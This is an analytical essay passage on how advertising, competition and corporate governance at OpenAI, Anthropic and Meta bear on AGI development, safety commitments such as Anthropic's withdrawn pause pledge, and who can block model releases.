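Advertising earns more when many people use a free service often, so it gives a lab reasons to make its models cheap, quick and pleasant to return to, and less reason to make them more capable. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) reports that Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. Demis Hassabis warned in January 2026 that rushing ads into AI assistants could undermine users' trust, and said Google had "no plans" for them in Gemini, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). Google can afford to wait, because its advertising business already brings in $265 billion a year,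 according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic has promised to stay free of advertising, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), but it earns most of its money from businesses, so it has less to gain from ads.

There is little evidence so far that advertising has redirected OpenAI's research. The company published hundreds of mathematical results in the same year that it began selling ads. But its advertising business is young, and the pressure to redirect research would grow with ad revenue.

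Rivals' releases push companies to release their own models sooner. When people began saying in late 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" and OpenAI hurried out a new model. OpenAI had held GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, when it had no comparable competitor. A rushed release takes researchers away from longer projects, but it also gets improvements to users sooner. The Wall Street Journal reported that the code red postponed work on advertising and shopping agents so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. Competing over the main model may distract a company from AGI less than developing many side products does. The duties of a public benefit corporation, restated in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), don't specify how fast the company should release its models.

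### Would a lab close to AGI bother with advertisements?

Some critics treat advertising as evidence of what a lab really believes. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport contrasts Altman's 2021 prediction that software would do more and more of people's work with OpenAI's strategy four years later, which he describes as betting on advertisements and AI-generated pornography. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Blurry Future of Sora*, he writes that a company that expected its technology to run much of the economy soon wouldn't be "seeking to make a quick buck selling ads" beside fake videos of historical figures wrestling.

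The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely a lab is to sell advertisements if it doesn't expect AGI soon. Suppose 90% of labs that don't expect AGI soon would sell them, along with 60% of labs that do. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI expected AGI soon should then lower it to 40%, which is a real change but not a decisive one. To make the argument decisive, Newport would have to show that a lab expecting AGI soon would almost never sell advertisements.

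Commercial products may well help a lab pursue AGI by bringing in money. A lab that expects AGI in 2028 still has to pay its bills in 2026, and internal documents reported by The Information projected that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of that year. Even after Cyber Monday, advertising was bringing in only $3 billion a year, about 6% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute, but a new source of revenue can reassure investors.

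Advertising also pays for a free service. *Putting ads in AI*, an article from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that advertising is the best way to bring something on the internet to as many people as possible. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The argument fits OpenAI's stated aim of bringing AGI to everyone, but it explains the ads in ChatGPT better than it explains Sora.

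Google is the hardest case for Newport to explain. It bought DeepMind in 2014 and has since funded the lab's pursuit of AGI largely with advertising revenue. Few people would take Google's advertising business as evidence that Hassabis doesn't believe in AGI.

Later events also weaken the argument. OpenAI shut Sora about six months after launching the app, and its research continued. But a narrower version of the argument still holds. An advertising business takes years to build, and in the model above, a lab one year from AGI gains nothing by serving customers. OpenAI's decision to hire people to sell advertisements in 2026 is therefore evidence that it wasn't confident of having AGI within months, but almost no evidence about whether it expected AGI by 2028 or 2030.

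### Rating the first five purposes

The ratings below are judgements about late 2026. They apply the four tests to each purpose apart from AGI itself.

| Purpose | Money | Compute | Learning | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Strong help at Google; small so far at OpenAI | Cheap per answer, costly in total | Little | Mixed: users want accuracy, advertisers want clicks |
| Office work | Strong help, especially at Anthropic | Heavy use, much of it paid for | Strong for coding, less certain elsewhere | Mostly good, where customers can check the work |
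| Everything assistant | Unproven | Very heavy use per person | Some: long tasks on unfamiliar websites | Mixed: commissions could bias the agent |
| Companions | Weak | Light | Little | Poor: approval and time spent reward flattery |
| Scientific discovery | Weak for now | Overlaps with the lab's own research | Strong where a computer can check the answer | Good: an error eventually shows |

The everything assistant is the hardest product to rate. It would teach models to work through long tasks in settings nobody prepared for them, which they must be able to do to count as AGI. But most people will use it for free, and one errand can take as much computing as hundreds of ordinary questions. If a lab gave it to a billion people before it became cheap to run, demand would strain the lab's computing supply as the image generator's did, but on a much larger scale.

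Scientific discovery earns little money but does well by nearly every other measure, so a lab with generous investors has more reason to pursue it than a lab that depends on sales.

Office work has the best ratings, but they would change if AGI were close. A lab five years from AGI can use this year's revenue to fund several years of research, while a lab one year away would gain only what it learned from its customers. It could learn much of that by giving its agents to its own researchers, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do.

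## Who decides when profit and mission conflict?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the law lets directors put the mission ahead of profit but rarely requires them to. The power to choose the directors therefore matters more than the wording of the mission. Seven founders share that power with a trust at Anthropic, a non-profit foundation holds it at OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg holds it at Meta. No independent body is publicly known to have stopped any of the three from releasing a model.

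### What the law asks of directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only as far as doing so also benefits shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their boards must balance shareholders' interests with the interests of other people affected and the company's public purpose, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

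Public benefit status matters most when a company is for sale. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that concern.

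The statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. It protects a director whose decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director biased.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Delaware court first applied this test on July 29, 2026. A private company had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. The court dismissed the case, holding that the directors had to balance all three interests and so did not have to aim only for the best price. But the plaintiffs had complained mainly about their own money, so nobody yet knows how a court would treat a board accused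 of neglecting the public benefit.

Suppose a board can release a model now or spend three months on further tests and lose $5 billion in sales. Either choice is probably safe from lawsuits if the directors study the evidence and have a sensible reason.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which many investment funds could easily hold. But a fund is more likely to complain about lost profits than about a neglected mission, and people the company harms can't sue under this law. The board must also report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it chooses its own objectives and standards, and the law doesn't require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

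### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to adapt its governance to the challenges it expects from transformative AI. The Trust has seats for five people with no financial stake in the company, who elect their own successors. Its four members in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

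Anthropic's prospectus says the Trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the directors. Ortutay explains that the wording is qualified because the Trust chooses only three of the seven directors by itself. The other shareholders choose three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

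The founders control the shareholders' three seats through a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how that share votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Their combined shares are about a tenth of the company, but they keep their voting majority however many new shares Anthropic sells. They lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, hold shares with no general vote.

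According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees, who have a special class of votes on certain matters, side with them. Employees are not neutral about a decision that would lower the value of their shares, even if they care a great deal about the mission.

Accounts of the Trust's other powers conflict. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts may be partly true. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the IPO, Anthropic had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the Trust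 could object through its directors.

Even the Trust's majority has been fragile. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that directors chosen by the Trust first became a majority on April 14, 2026. One of them resigned in May. By early October the Trust had not filled the seat, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and gave Dario Amodei, as chief executive, the deciding vote in a tie.

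Anthropic also has to pay for the computing it has committed to buy, whatever its voting rules and whoever sits on its board, so holding back a new model for long could be hard to afford.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. California's attorney general secured this power in a written agreement with OpenAI, so a public official has an interest in the committee keeping it.

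This is formally a stronger check than Anthropic's Trust, but in practice Sam Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

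OpenAI's directors have used their power against management once. On November 17, 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety.

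Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks people appointed to guard a company's mission can end up undermining it. His paper with Idan Reiter, described in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors decided to stop sales through the brand's Israeli licensee. Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent rights, then spun off its ice cream business.

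Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because, before the IPO, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust. He expected this threat to make the trustees cautious, which would help the Trust survive. But a trust that backs down whenever investors seriously object would not protect the mission when doing so was expensive. Fried and Reiter also had only three companies to study, and Anthropic's arrangement had not yet been tested.

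Microsoft influences OpenAI's future through a contract rather than votes. Their October 2025 agreement left an independent panel to verify any claim of AGI and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models, including those built after AGI, to 2032. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would run to 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Announcing AGI would therefore no longer free OpenAI from its main commercial obligations to Microsoft.

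### Meta, where one person decides

Meta is an ordinary corporation, and Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes. He can ignore investors who want quicker profits, and he did so for years while Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality. Shareholders also could not outvote him if he decided to withhold a model he considered too dangerous, or to release it.

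| Company | Directors' legal duty | Who chooses the board | Who outside management could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Balance three interests | The Trust chooses three, the founders' votes decide three, and the last needs both | Nobody clearly named in the prospectus |
| OpenAI | Balance three interests | The Foundation | The Foundation's safety committee |
| Meta | Serve shareholders | Zuckerberg | Nobody |

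The entry for Anthropic reflects the view of Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending decisions about dangerous models to the board.

### The price of refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons is the clearest case of a lab turning down business on principle. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about four days of revenue at its early 2026 rate. Being labelled a supply-chain risk was a bigger threat because it could also drive away companies that work for the Pentagon. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement to supply the military.

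Courts have disagreed about the label. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

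The dispute did not visibly hurt Anthropic's total sales, which more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Its leaders couldn't have known that in February, so the refusal is still good evidence that they were sincere. It is weaker evidence about the company's structure, because Anthropic's managers made the decision themselves and there is no sign that the Trust had to push them.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

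Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made training stronger models conditional on safety measures. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the sirens. A longtime critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in the same way.

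In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Because the company can rewrite its own policy, it is bound only until it wants to change that policy. The Trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board, so the decision is not evidence of how a Trust-appointed majority would have voted.

The company's reason is that a lab that pauses alone hands the lead to rivals who may be less careful. A simple calculation shows when that holds. Suppose a lab's leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if they stay ahead, 15% if a less careful rival takes the lead, and 5% if everyone pauses. If rivals join the pause with probability q, the risk after pausing, in per cent, is

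5q + 15(1 − q)

This is below 10 only if q is more than one half. But if the rival is nearly as careful, so that its lead would mean a risk of 11%, pausing is better whenever q is more than one sixth. The argument therefore depends on how much safer the lab is than its rivals. Each lab makes that judgement about itself and has a large financial stake in the answer.

Critics reject Anthropic's view of itself. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe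 before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Their number shows how widely people distrust the company, but it doesn't show whether anyone would be safer if one company paused alone. The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's prospectus describes the plan its chief executive warns about.

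### Limits that every lab would share

If pausing alone is useless, the labs should welcome a joint pause. In April Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". On November 30 he and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

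They suggest perplexity as the measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that labs could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. A limit loose enough to allow GPT-4o, for example, could also have allowed the far more capable o3.

The exchange is encouraging because two direct competitors published comparable data within weeks. But neither has accepted a limit, and the proposal won't constrain OpenAI until a limit applies to a model it wants to build. The labs would also need a trusted body to judge the safeguards, and they would probably need a government to be involved, since competitors who agree to hold back products can violate antitrust law.

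### Signs that a mission binds

Outsiders can't observe sincerity, but they can look for decisions that a company interested only in profit would have been unlikely to make.

| Evidence | Closest case so far | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A costly refusal | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Management chose it, and total sales kept growing |
| A published threshold that the company keeps | Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause | Anthropic withdrew it without ever announcing a pause |
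| An independent body overruling management | OpenAI's board dismissing Altman | The decision lasted four days, and the review found that safety was not the reason |

Anthropic may be about to reach its published threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which could provide a better test of whether a lab sticks to such a threshold. If Anthropic crosses it and then delays a profitable model until the safeguards its policy requires are ready, the policy will have constrained it. If it rewrites the threshold first, outsiders will have reason to expect it to do so again.

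A lack of public vetoes is limited evidence that a safety committee is ineffective, because managers may drop a plan they expect the committee to reject, and the committee may demand changes in private. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well these companies are governed because they have to disclose so little. If OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust published how often they had objected to a decision, and what management did next, outsiders could tell an effective check from one that never objects.
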